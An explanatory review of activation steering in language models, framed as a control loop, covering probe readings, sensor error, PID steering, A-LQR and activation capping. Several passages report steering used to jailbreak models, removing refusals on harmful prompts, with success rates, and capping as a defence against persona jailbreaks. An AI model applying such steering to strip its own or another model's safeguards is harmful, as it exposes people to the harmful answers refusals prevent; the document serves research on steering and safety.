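# The measured error in activation steering: targets, readings and how far linear probes can be trusted

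## What steering changes and what a control loop needs

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. It edits the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its input, and leaves the weights learned in training unchanged. Researchers use it to make models less toxic or more truthful, to keep their writing in a given style and, in security tests, to stop them refusing requests. The usual alternative is further training, which needs far more computing power and can damage performance on unrelated tasks.

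Nobody knows in advance how hard to push when steering a model. If the push is too weak, the text doesn't change, and if it is too strong, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. Several recent papers use a method from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and cruise control. The method is to measure the current state, compare it with a target, and push according to the difference, which is called the measured error. How well this works depends on the quality of the measurement, which is hard to establish in a language model.

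### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write out for a vector x:

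x_mid = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = x_mid + MLP(Norm(x_mid))

Norm stands for a rescaling step. Both lines are additions, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and the contributions of every block so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

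Additive steering puts one more term into the total:

h' = h + a·v

Here v is the concept direction, a vector that stands for something like truthfulness or refusal, and a is the strength. The later layers then process h' exactly as they would have processed h. The size of a means little by itself, because the scale of activations differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A step of length 1 is therefore about ten standard deviations along a typical direction in the Llama model and less than a sixtieth of one in the Gemma model, so Sadeghi and Becker make the push proportional to the length of h.

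### Two ways to obtain a concept direction

Both common recipes start from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sets them side by side, using 50 synthetic examples of each kind. The difference of means subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻)

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the N texts with the concept and the M texts without it. The other recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score w·h + b and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)], where c is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. The weights w then serve as the steering vector.

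The difference of means and a linear probe usually give different vectors. The difference of means ignores how widely activations vary within each set, whereas the probe gives little weight to directions in which both sets vary a lot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case in which the two sets overlap heavily along the difference of means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. A method can therefore use one vector to score activations (the read direction) and another to change them (the write direction).

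Scoring an activation h along a direction v means projecting h onto the line through v, which gives the point on that line closest to h. If v has length 1, the point's position along the line is the dot product v·h. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the projection is 3. Adding 4·v gives h' = (7.4, 3.2), whose projection is 7. The reading would rise by 4 for any h, since v·(h + a·v) = v·h + a. So if a method reads and writes along the same direction, the reading at the edited layer changes by a, whatever happens to the concept. If it reads along a different direction w, the reading changes by a·(w·v), which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular.

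Two more quantities recur in the experiments. AUROC measures how well a probe detects a concept. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions p and q differ. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, and is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model gives two possible next tokens 50% each and steering shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence of the original distribution from the steered one is about 0.51 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Sadeghi and Becker average KL divergence over neutral sentences to measure the side effect of steering. They compare directions at an equal side effect, so that no direction looks better merely because it disturbs the model more.

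### The parts of a control loop

Åström and Murray (2006), in their control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, use the thermostat as their simplest example. It measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and runs the heating according to the difference. Suppose a thermostat mounted beside the heater is set to 21 degrees. The air around it soon reaches 21 while the room is still at 17. The thermostat then turns the heating off and the room stays cold, even though every component has worked as designed. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency* warns householders that air vents and direct sunlight can cause similar false readings.

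Lecture notes from the University of Illinois call the system being controlled the plant and the device that acts on it the actuator. The parts of a control loop map onto a language model as follows.

| Part | Heated room | Steered language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled system (plant) | The room | The layers after the edit, and the text they go on to produce |
| Sensor | Thermometer | A probe or projection, w·h + b |
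| Target reading (setpoint) | 21 on the dial | A chosen value or range of the score |
| Measured error | Dial minus thermometer | Target score minus current score |
| Controller | The rule for switching the heater | The rule that turns the error into an amount of steering |
| Actuator | The heater | The addition of a·v to h |

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built a loop that makes each of these parts explicit. At each token, their method calculates a reading ŝ by projecting the activation onto a direction, subtracting the typical value and dividing by the standard deviation. The target s* is in the same units, so s* = 0 means average alignment with the desired behaviour. The error is e = s* − ŝ. Their controller keeps the strength *a* fixed and varies how often it is applied. The probability of steering a token is p₀ + κₚ·e + κᵢ·ē, limited to between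 0 and 1, where ē is a running average of recent errors and p₀, κₚ and κᵢ are constants. A long drift below the target therefore leads to more steering than a single dip. They also prove that the loop is stable, assuming that each steered token shifts the next reading by a constant amount on average. The proof applies to ŝ and does not establish that ŝ tracks the concept.

This design is closed loop, because the current reading determines the amount of steering. Steering by an amount fixed in advance is open loop, like a heater on a timer. Nearly all existing methods work this way, using one coefficient for every input, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues call their PID steering, which combines the error with its running sum and its rate of change, closed loop. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based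 Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) instead call it effectively open loop, because it computes its steering signals before the model receives the input.

Åström and Murray list among the drawbacks of feedback that it can carry sensor noise into the system. A heater on a timer doesn't use a thermometer, so a badly placed one can't affect it. In a closed loop, every error in the reading affects the heating, and the same is true of steering.

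### Measured error, true error and sensor error

It helps to distinguish four quantities. The concept state is the condition inside the model that the operator cares about, such as how far its processing at this point favours a truthful answer. The reading is the number a probe returns for that state, and the target reading is the number the operator wants it to return. The behaviour is the text the model produces, which also depends on the remaining layers and the choice of tokens. In the cold room example, the actual temperature is 17 degrees, the reading and the target reading are both 21, and the behaviour is whether people keep their coats on.

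Three errors follow. The measured error is the target reading minus the current reading, here 0. The true error is the distance between the desired state and the actual one, here 4 degrees. The sensor error is the part of the reading that does not come from the thing it is supposed to measure, here also 4 degrees. In a room, where all of these share a unit,

true error = measured error + sensor error

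A controller acts only on the measured error. If it brings that error to zero, the remaining true error equals the sensor error, which better control cannot reduce.

For a language model, the equation is only schematic, because a concept state has no agreed unit. The target can also include traits other than the intended one. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) sets the target at the average projection of the positive examples plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If those examples are more formal than the negative ones as well as better aligned, the direction may pick up formality, and then the target will include some of it too.

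In metrology, the science of measurement, "measurement error" means the sensor's error, not the difference that a controller acts on. Under the international vocabulary's entry, JCGM's *measurement error*, this error is known when someone can calibrate the instrument against a standard of negligible uncertainty, but not when the reference is supposed to be the one true value of the quantity.

In one robotics experiment, the steering error could be measured without a probe. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a model that moves a robot arm, with the height of the arm as the concept. The simulator reports that height directly, so the error is the target height (twice the starting height) minus the actual height. A strong fixed push cut the average task completion rate from 71.37% to 27.37%, whereas a PID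 controller kept it at 71%. However, the simulator's readings also show that the PID controller left most of the error in place, since the arm's mean height stayed within half a centimetre of its unsteered value in all four groups of tasks.

Nothing comparable exists for truthfulness or refusal inside a language model. Researchers have to infer the state, often from the behaviour it is supposed to cause. *Don't Ask* (2026) validates its probes partly by generating two responses to each user message, one steered up a probe's direction and one steered down it, and having an external model judge the result. Accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 across 32 combinations of model and concept, with a median of 0.82. This is decent evidence that the directions are related to their concepts, but it does not give the sensor error of any single reading, and it tests the direction mainly as a way to change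 text. A second check tests reading more directly, using responses that the model was instructed to write from one pole of the concept.

High accuracy on labelled texts cannot replace the missing gauge either. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a thermometer that always reads four degrees too high would have an AUROC of 1 for telling warm rooms from cold ones, but it would still stop the heating at 17 degrees when the target is 21. The error can also vary with other attributes of the text. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares a score equal to the concept T (1 if present, 0 if absent) with a score T + αN, where N is another attribute and α is between 0 and 1. Both have an AUROC of 1, but the second changes whenever N does. Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that other features can shift their reading because concept directions are not perfectly perpendicular,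 but they report that the approximation is good enough for steering in practice.

Steering has no gauge that fixes what the error is, and work on the subject has defined it in four ways. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the mean activation on one set of texts minus the mean on another. Skifstad and colleagues compute it separately for each input, as the distance between that input's reading and a target reading. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) focuses on the curved surface where a model's activations lie instead of on directions, so the error becomes the distance from a state the model reaches without steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) scores a steering edit by its effect on the next-token prediction, which makes the error a shortfall in the output.

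## First view: the error is the gap between two group averages

Most steering methods are open loop, meaning they don't measure their effect and correct for it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these methods still have a measured error, which is the steering vector itself.

Nguyen's group controls the whole activation, so the error is a vector with thousands of entries. The target is the activation that a prompt with the desired property produces at a given layer, and the current value is the activation that a prompt without the property produces. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, so the group averages them over a set of prompts with the property (the target prompts) and a set without it (the source prompts). The error at layer k is the difference between these two means, r(k), which the group calls the expected tracking error. A proportional controller applies a push equal to a fixed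 multiple of the error, so adding K_p·r(k) to the activation is proportional control with gain K_p.

### Layers as time steps

A control loop also needs time, because a push at one moment has to affect the error at the next. In this account the layers play the part of time steps. The derivation writes steering as a continuous process,

dx/dt = f(steer(x, K_p·r)) − x

and then takes a step of length one. The −x cancels against the previous value of x, which leaves

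x(k) = f_k(steer(x(k−1), K_p·r(k−1)))

A steered model edits the activation from the previous layer and runs the next layer on the result. Three established methods differ only in the edit and in the runs that r comes from.

| Method | Edit | Runs that supply r(k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Addition | x + α·r | Unedited runs |
| Directional ablation | x − r·(r·x), with r of length 1 | Unedited runs |
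| Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) | x + α·r | Runs with the edits at earlier layers in place |

Directional ablation fits the scheme less well than the other two. It sets the projection onto r to r·x − r·x = 0 for every input, so the amount it removes depends on the input. It behaves more like a controller with a target reading of zero than like a constant push.

The last column of the table matters because a shift at one layer carries over to the next. Suppose that on unedited runs the gap between the averages is 2 at layer 10, and layer 11 passes it on unchanged. Adding 2 at both layers then moves the average at layer 11 to 2 beyond the target. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid this by estimating the shift for the first layer, running the texts again with that shift in place, estimating the second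 shift from the result, and so on. In the example, the second estimate is 0. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the two procedures for Mean-AcT, the layer-by-layer version lowered the share of toxic outputs from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B.

### Why a gap remains

Suppose two source inputs have readings of −3 and +1 along the concept direction, so their average is −1. If the target texts average +1, the gap is 2, and the edit adds 2 to each reading, giving −1 and +3. The group average is now on target and the measured error is 0. But the first input is still 2 short of the target, and the second, which was on target before the edit, is now 2 past it.

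These two misses cancel only as long as the following layers treat both inputs alike. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first input's distance from the target by 1.1 and the second's by 0.9. The distances of +2 and −2 become +2.2 and −1.8, and the average gap is back, at 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues derive the general form, with ē for the average gap and u for the push:

ē(k+1) = Ā(k)·ē(k) − Ā(k)·u(k) + w(k)

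Ā(k) is the layer's local slope (its Jacobian matrix), averaged over inputs. Part of the disturbance w(k) is the mean, over inputs, of the slope's deviation from its average times the gap's deviation from its average. In the example, this is (0.1 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−2))/2 = 0.2. Another part comes from the curvature of the layers. In control engineering, a disturbance usually comes from outside the system, like a gust of wind, but here most of it comes from the variation between inputs that averaging removes.

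Their Proposition 1 says what proportional control can do about it. With u = K_p·ē, the effect of the initial gap dies out over the layers if K_p is close enough to 1 (within 1/M, where M bounds the size of Ā). If Ā and w settle to constant values, the gap settles too, at

ē = (I − (1 − K_p)·Ā)⁻¹·w

which is non-zero whenever w is. At K_p = 1 the expression reduces to w. Each push removes the gap that the layer inherited, and the next layer opens a new one.

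A proportional push is zero when the error is zero, so it can't hold out against a standing disturbance. PID steering adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1))

The integral term is K_i times the running sum of past gaps, so it keeps pushing after the gap has closed. If the sensor is biased, the sum accumulates the bias too. In the example, the integral term has to supply an extra push of 0.2. The total push of 2.2 leaves distances of +1.8 and −2.2, and the next layer turns these into +1.98 and −1.98, which average 0. The integral term can therefore close the gap between the averages, but each input still misses by about 2. The running sum also tends to carry the average past the target. The derivative term, with gain K_d, responds to the change in the gap since the last layer and damps this overshoot.

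The stability proof for the integral version contains a sign error. It bounds the sizes of the gap and the running sum using a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (q, Mh) and (1, 1), where q bounds the proportional part of the loop and h is the size of the integral gain. The proof takes the determinant to be q + Mh, but it is q − Mh. With the correct sign, one eigenvalue exceeds 1 for any positive integral gain, so the bound grows without limit and doesn't establish stability. The result holds when the error is a single number and every layer has the same positive slope. For a real network, both this result and the PID stability theorem that builds on it lack a proof.

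### What the experiments found

Nguyen's group first tested the theory on activations, using a 150-layer model with random weights and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They plotted the dot product of the average gap at layer k with the initial gap. Under proportional control, the curve fell and then levelled off away from zero. With the integral term, it dipped well below zero before settling close to zero, and the derivative term made the dip much smaller. The large dip must belong to the random model, because the axis labels for Qwen only run from 0 to 0.01.

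This is reasonable support for the equation, but it provides little evidence about concepts, since a model with random weights hasn't learned any. The dot product also measures the gap only along its initial direction. If the edits opened a gap in a new direction, the curve would stay at zero.

The main behavioural test used 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, then used a classifier to measure the share of toxic outputs. Skifstad and colleagues later ran the same kind of test, tuning each method themselves. PID-AcT is Mean-AcT with the integral and derivative terms added.

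| Experiment | Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68 ± 0.21% | 0.51 ± 0.21% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21 ± 0.41% | 0.72 ± 0.49% |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50 ± 0.24% | 0.86 ± 0.36% |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 5.14% | 0.72 ± 0.23% | 0.70 ± 0.16% |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.64 ± 0.51% | 3.52 ± 0.55% |

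Both methods clearly reduce toxicity on the two smaller models. In the first experiment, PID's advantage over the plain mean shift is about as large as the spread between runs, and it disappears in the second. Neither method helps on Qwen2.5-14B.

The other large test was jailbreaking, or steering a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. On seven standard models, PID steering raised the success rate over a plain difference of means by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. The test set was a fifth of the AdvBench collection, about 104 prompts, so each prompt is about one percentage point and most of these gains amount to one or two prompts. The gain was much larger on a version of Gemma2-9B with extra training to keep refusing beyond the first few words. The plain difference of means succeeded on 11.9% of prompts and PID steering on 34.8%, too large a difference to be explained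 by a few prompts.

### A unit for steering strength

If the error is the gap between the two averages, that gap is also a natural unit for the size of the push. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, scale each direction so that a coefficient of +1 moves the average "off" activation (μ₋, without the behaviour) onto the average "on" activation (μ₊, with it). The difference of means needs no scaling for this, since μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊. The weights of a logistic-regression probe usually point in a different direction, so moving along them can make the two averages agree only in their projection onto that direction.

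On this view, one unit of steering should have about the same effect as switching from one group to the other. We can check this with Bajwa and Poesio's main measure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads a transcript without the behaviour, with steering applied to the transcript's tokens, and then answers whether the behaviour is present. The score is the change in P(YES) − P(NO), divided by the change that a transcript with the behaviour would cause. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as a transcript with the behaviour.

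On transcripts unlike the training data, one unit of the difference of means scored about 0.72 for high-stakes situations and 0.13 for deception in role-play. For sycophancy, on maths questions built to the training template, it scored −0.92, nearly a full gap in the wrong direction. The total dose was more than one unit, because five consecutive layers each received a full unit, calibrated to that layer's gap, and the later layers also carried the effects of the earlier edits. One unit is useful for putting different directions on the same scale, but it doesn't add a fixed amount of the concept.

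### Matching distributions instead of averages

Two groups can differ in more than their averages. Rodríguez and colleagues compared individual entries of the activation on toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B and found that the spreads differ as well. A constant shift then overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others, and can leave activations where the model rarely has them. Their remedy comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost of movement. If the source values follow a bell curve with mean m_a and standard deviation σ_a, and the target values one with m_b and σ_b, the cheapest map is

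T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)·(a − m_a)

When the two groups have equal spreads, this becomes the mean shift, a + (m_b − m_a). The difference of means is therefore the special case in which the groups differ only in position.

In the earlier example, the source readings of −3 and +1 have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the target readings are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The map sends −3 to 0 and +1 to 2, so the pushes are +3 and +1. The constant push of +2 sends the same inputs to −1 and +3, both outside the range of the target readings.

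The Linear-AcT method treats each entry of the activation separately. It sorts the source and target values, pairs them by rank and fits a straight line. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards T(a). In an experiment that steered Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts, Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, where a judge model found the concept in a median of 87% of the generated sentences. The mean shift worked best near λ = 2.5, which moves activations by 2.5 times the gap between the averages.

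In the original Linear-AcT tests, matching the spread as well as the mean (Linear-AcT) gave almost the same toxicity as shifting the mean alone (Mean-AcT), with 0.56% against 0.54% on Gemma2-2B and 1.35% against 1.38% on Llama3-8B. But when Skifstad and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-14B, Linear-AcT brought toxicity down to 0.78%, while Mean-AcT left it at 3.64%.

Fitting a straight line for each entry still treats a group as a single cloud of points. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests form several clusters in activation space, so a single shift may suit none of them well. Their method, CHaRS, divides each group into clusters, uses optimal transport to match source clusters with target clusters, and computes a shift for each matched pair. A new activation then receives a weighted average of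 these shifts, with the most weight on those from the nearest clusters.

In jailbreaking tests with additive steering, CHaRS beat the single shift on all seven models. The success rate rose from 91.4% to 98.1% on Gemma2-9B and from 82.7% to 89.4% on Qwen2.5-32B, but by only one point on Qwen2.5-14B. The test set was again about 104 prompts, but a gain on all seven models is harder to explain by chance than a gain on one. CHaRS has to compare each new activation with the cluster centres, so it already takes a kind of reading while the model runs.

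*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the two endpoint distributions do not determine how activations should move between them. Sending −3 to 2 and +1 to 0 would match the target readings just as well as the map above. Optimal transport selects the map above because it moves the activations less (a total squared distance of 10, against 26). That is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that an input ends up where the same text would have been with the concept present. The group labels can at least come from behaviour. *DiMaS* (2026) applies transport maps to models that control robots, and sorts activations into source and target groups by a measured feature such as speed.

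### Averaging without a sensor

The best argument for group averages is that single activations are noisy, since each reflects the topic, the wording and the token's position as well as the concept. If readings vary with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 400 independent ones has a standard error of 0.1. Matched pairs help further. Bajwa and Poesio note that subtracting one member from the other cancels whatever the two share. Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the sets, such as one being more formal than the other.

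Like a heater on a timer, a fixed vector needs no sensor, and the operator has no threshold to maintain. Rodríguez and colleagues can also merge their linear maps into the model's existing layers, so steering adds no computing time.

Skifstad and colleagues, whose own method A-LQR computes each push from a live reading, see the lack of such a reading as the main weakness, and so object that even PID steering is effectively open loop. They are right about any new prompt, because every u(k) is fixed before the prompt arrives and the prompt's own distance from the target doesn't affect the push. The feedback that Nguyen and colleagues describe does exist, but it operates only during calibration, when the gap left after one layer's edit, averaged over the training prompts, determines the next layer's vector.

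It is less clear how much this affects results in practice. Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that acts on a live reading of each input. Its toxicity rates were close to those of PID-AcT on Gemma2-2B (0.80% against 0.86%) and Llama3-8B (0.66% against 0.70%), but far lower on Qwen2.5-14B (0.60% against 3.52%). The live reading may explain the difference on Qwen, but Inference-Time Intervention, an older method that adds fixed vectors at selected attention heads, reached 0.96% on the same model without one.

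## Second view: the error is one input's distance from a target reading

A second family of methods reads each activation while the model runs and pushes it according to its distance from a target. That distance is the error, a single number for one input at one layer. In the earlier example, with readings of −3 and +1 and a target of +1, a constant push of 2 left both readings 2 away from the target. If each activation is pushed by its own error instead, the pushes are 4 and 0, and both readings become +1.

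### The smallest edit that reaches a target

Suppose a linear probe returns the reading w·h and the operator wants it to equal t. An edit x has to satisfy w·(h + x) = t, or w·x = t − w·h. Many edits do so, because only the part of x that lies along w affects the reading. A part perpendicular to w would make the edit longer and leave the reading where it was, so the shortest edit is a multiple of w. Setting x = c·w and solving for c gives

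x = ((t − w·h)/||w||²)·w

If w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and t = 5, the reading is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, so the measured error is −5. Since ||w||² = 25, the multiplier c is −0.2 and the edit is (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and its reading is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. Changing only the first entry, by −5/3, would also bring the reading to 5, but that edit has a length of 1.67 instead of 1.

If the probe has a constant b, t − b replaces t. If the direction v has length 1, the edit is (t − v·h)·v, and Skifstad and colleagues prove that no shorter edit reaches the target.

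"Shortest" refers to distance in activation space, which is only a rough guide to how much the text will change. FishBack, a method that *Activation Flow* (2026) describes, also looks for the smallest step towards a target, but bases the step's length on how far it shifts the model's output probabilities.

### A-LQR: a target at every layer

The formula deals with one layer at a time and ignores what later layers do to the edit. Skifstad and colleagues designed A-LQR (activation linear quadratic regulator) to take this into account. At each layer k, they compute the difference of means, its length μ_k and its direction v_k, scaled to length 1. For the latest token's activation z_k, they then define

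feature strength: β_k = v_k·z_k

target: β*_k = λ·μ_k

error: α_k = β*_k − β_k

The operator chooses one value of λ for all layers. The gap between the two groups, μ_k, varies a lot with depth, so multiplying λ by μ_k scales the target to each layer. If the gap at some layer is 2 and λ is 1.5, the target is 3, and an activation with a reading of 1 has an error of 2.

To predict how a push will travel, A-LQR approximates each layer by its Jacobian A_k, which turns a small deviation entering the layer into the deviation that comes out. A linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering, then chooses the pushes u that minimise the total of

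δz·Q·δz + u·R·u

over all layers. Here δz is the deviation from the target state, and the matrices Q and R set the price of deviating and of pushing. Working backwards from the last layer yields a gain matrix K_k for each layer, and the push is

u_k = α_k·K_k·v_k

A scalar example shows what the gains do. Suppose a deviation x enters the last layer, which multiplies it by a, and the controller then adds u. The controller minimizes q(ax + u)² + ru², which gives u = −(q/(q + r))·a·x. With q = r = 1 and a = 1, it removes half the deviation. With a = 0.5, the layer itself halves the deviation, so the controller's push is half as large. A-LQR therefore leaves some of the error in place when removing it would take too large a push, whereas the minimum-norm edit always removes all of it. A-LQR also measures the error along v_k but pushes along K_k·v_k, which may point in a different direction.

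Computing Jacobians for every new prompt would be far too slow, so Skifstad's group computes them once, around the average activations of the examples with the desired property, and reuses the gains for every token. This works only if a layer's Jacobians are similar for different inputs. The group compared the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same topic. The linear model is therefore a fair approximation in the early and late layers but a rough one in the middle. With the gains stored, steering slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

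### What the tracking bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the steered activations can stray from a reference trajectory, a list of one activation per layer:

||δz_k|| ≤ ||Φ_k,1||·||δz_1|| + Σ ||Φ_k,i+1||·(||ε_i|| + ½·L_i·||δz_i||²)

where the sum runs over the layers i before k. Each Φ is a product of the matrices A − K for the layers in between, so it gives the share of an earlier deviation that survives to layer k. The term with L_i is the linearisation error, which grows with the curvature of the layer and the square of the deviation. The term ε_i arises because the reference consists of averages. Running a layer on the average of its inputs doesn't give exactly the average of its outputs.

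If every controlled layer halves the deviation it receives and adds at most 0.1 of new error, the deviation cannot settle above 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the controlled layers don't shrink deviations, the errors accumulate and the bound is of little use. A corollary uses the same reasoning to bound the reading's distance from its target, |v_k·z_k − β*_k|.

The theorem assumes that the layers are smooth, with limited curvature near the reference. The proofs also rely on two conditions that A-LQR, as used in the experiments, does not meet. First, they assume that the controller responds to the whole deviation δz, but it responds only to the part along v_k. Second, the corollary requires the reference trajectory to have the target reading at every layer. The Jacobians are computed at the average of the positive examples, and the reading of that average equals λ·μ_k only by coincidence. The bound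 held at every layer in 10 runs on Gemma-2-2B, but in those runs, as in the proofs, the controller tracked a complete reference trajectory.

Even if both gaps in the proof were closed, the bound would limit only the measured error, not the sensor error that arises when a reading misses the concept. Its error terms come from linearisation and from the averaged reference. The corollary takes the direction v_k as a given unit vector, so it would hold equally well for a direction picked at random.

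### How well A-LQR steers

The main tests compare A-LQR with the live PID controller, which steers toward the same targets without a model of the layers. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers to the misleading questions in the TruthfulQA dataset, multiplied by the share of informative answers.

| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered | Live PID | A-LQR | Truthfulness score: unsteered | Live PID | A-LQR |
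| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2% | 61.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3% | 78.5% | 84.7% |

These effects are large, and on toxicity A-LQR beats all the open-loop methods on the first three models. The reduction was less complete on Llama-3.1-70B, where toxicity fell from 5.64% to 1.12%. The live PID controller already achieves much of the improvement in most rows, so a good part of the gain is due to the live reading and its target.

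Steering worsened other measures in several of these tests. Skifstad and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. In the toxicity test, A-LQR raised perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26 on Gemma2-2B and from 8.96 to 22.35 on Qwen2.5-3B. With the truthfulness settings, Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

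Jailbreaking gave the most mixed result. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct refused all 104 harmful test prompts when unsteered. It refused none under A-LQR, but gave a harmful answer to only 14%. In most cases, it neither refused nor complied. Skifstad's group concludes that "not refusing" and "complying" are related but distinct inside the model, at least at the last token. Applying the same controller to every token raised the success rate to 77%.

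### Activation capping: a floor for the reading

A-LQR pulls every reading towards one value, including readings that were already acceptable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead set a limit and change only the readings that cross it. The concept they steer is how closely a chat model keeps to its default character, the helpful Assistant it was trained to play. They had models answer 240 questions both normally and in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean over the roles the model fully adopted.

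Models tend to drift along this axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions of the model's own nature. To test whether this drift matters, Lu's group gave Qwen 3 32B a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The reading in the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

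Their remedy, activation capping, updates the activation by

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis and τ the threshold. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the edit adds 2·v and the reading rises to 5. If the reading is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite the name, the rule is therefore a floor, and below the floor it is the minimum-norm edit with t = τ.

Lu and colleagues set τ using the projections from 912,000 generated responses per model, which included both normal answers and role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. They note that the average Assistant response also lies near this point. The percentiles probably count down from the Assistant end. Otherwise the Assistant should have a high percentile, because it sits close to one extreme of the range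 of roles. An appendix also describes the 1st percentile as stricter than the 25th. If so, about three quarters of the calibration responses would fall below the floor.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, probably because every later layer adds to the residual stream and can bring the reading down again. Lu's group had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, and the best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

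With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a substantial share still worked with capping. Lu's group chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, which probably makes the figures look slightly better than they should.

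A floor taken from observed readings depends on the sample used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. The test projects the average default activation in each language onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3-32B and subtracts the English threshold. If the result is negative, the controller measures an error and steers the model to correct it, even when the model is behaving normally in that language.

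### Probabilities and angles as targets

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares the basic steering operations. Let p be an activation's projection onto a direction of length 1. Addition changes p to p + s for every token. A cap at threshold τ changes p to min(p, τ) and suits unwanted content that is already present, while a floor changes p to max(p, τ) and suits wanted content that is missing. Stricter thresholds have a stronger effect but alter more of the model's activations.

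A target probability is a floor or cap in different units. For a logistic probe, requiring a probability of at least p* is the same as requiring

w·h + b ≥ log(p*/(1 − p*))

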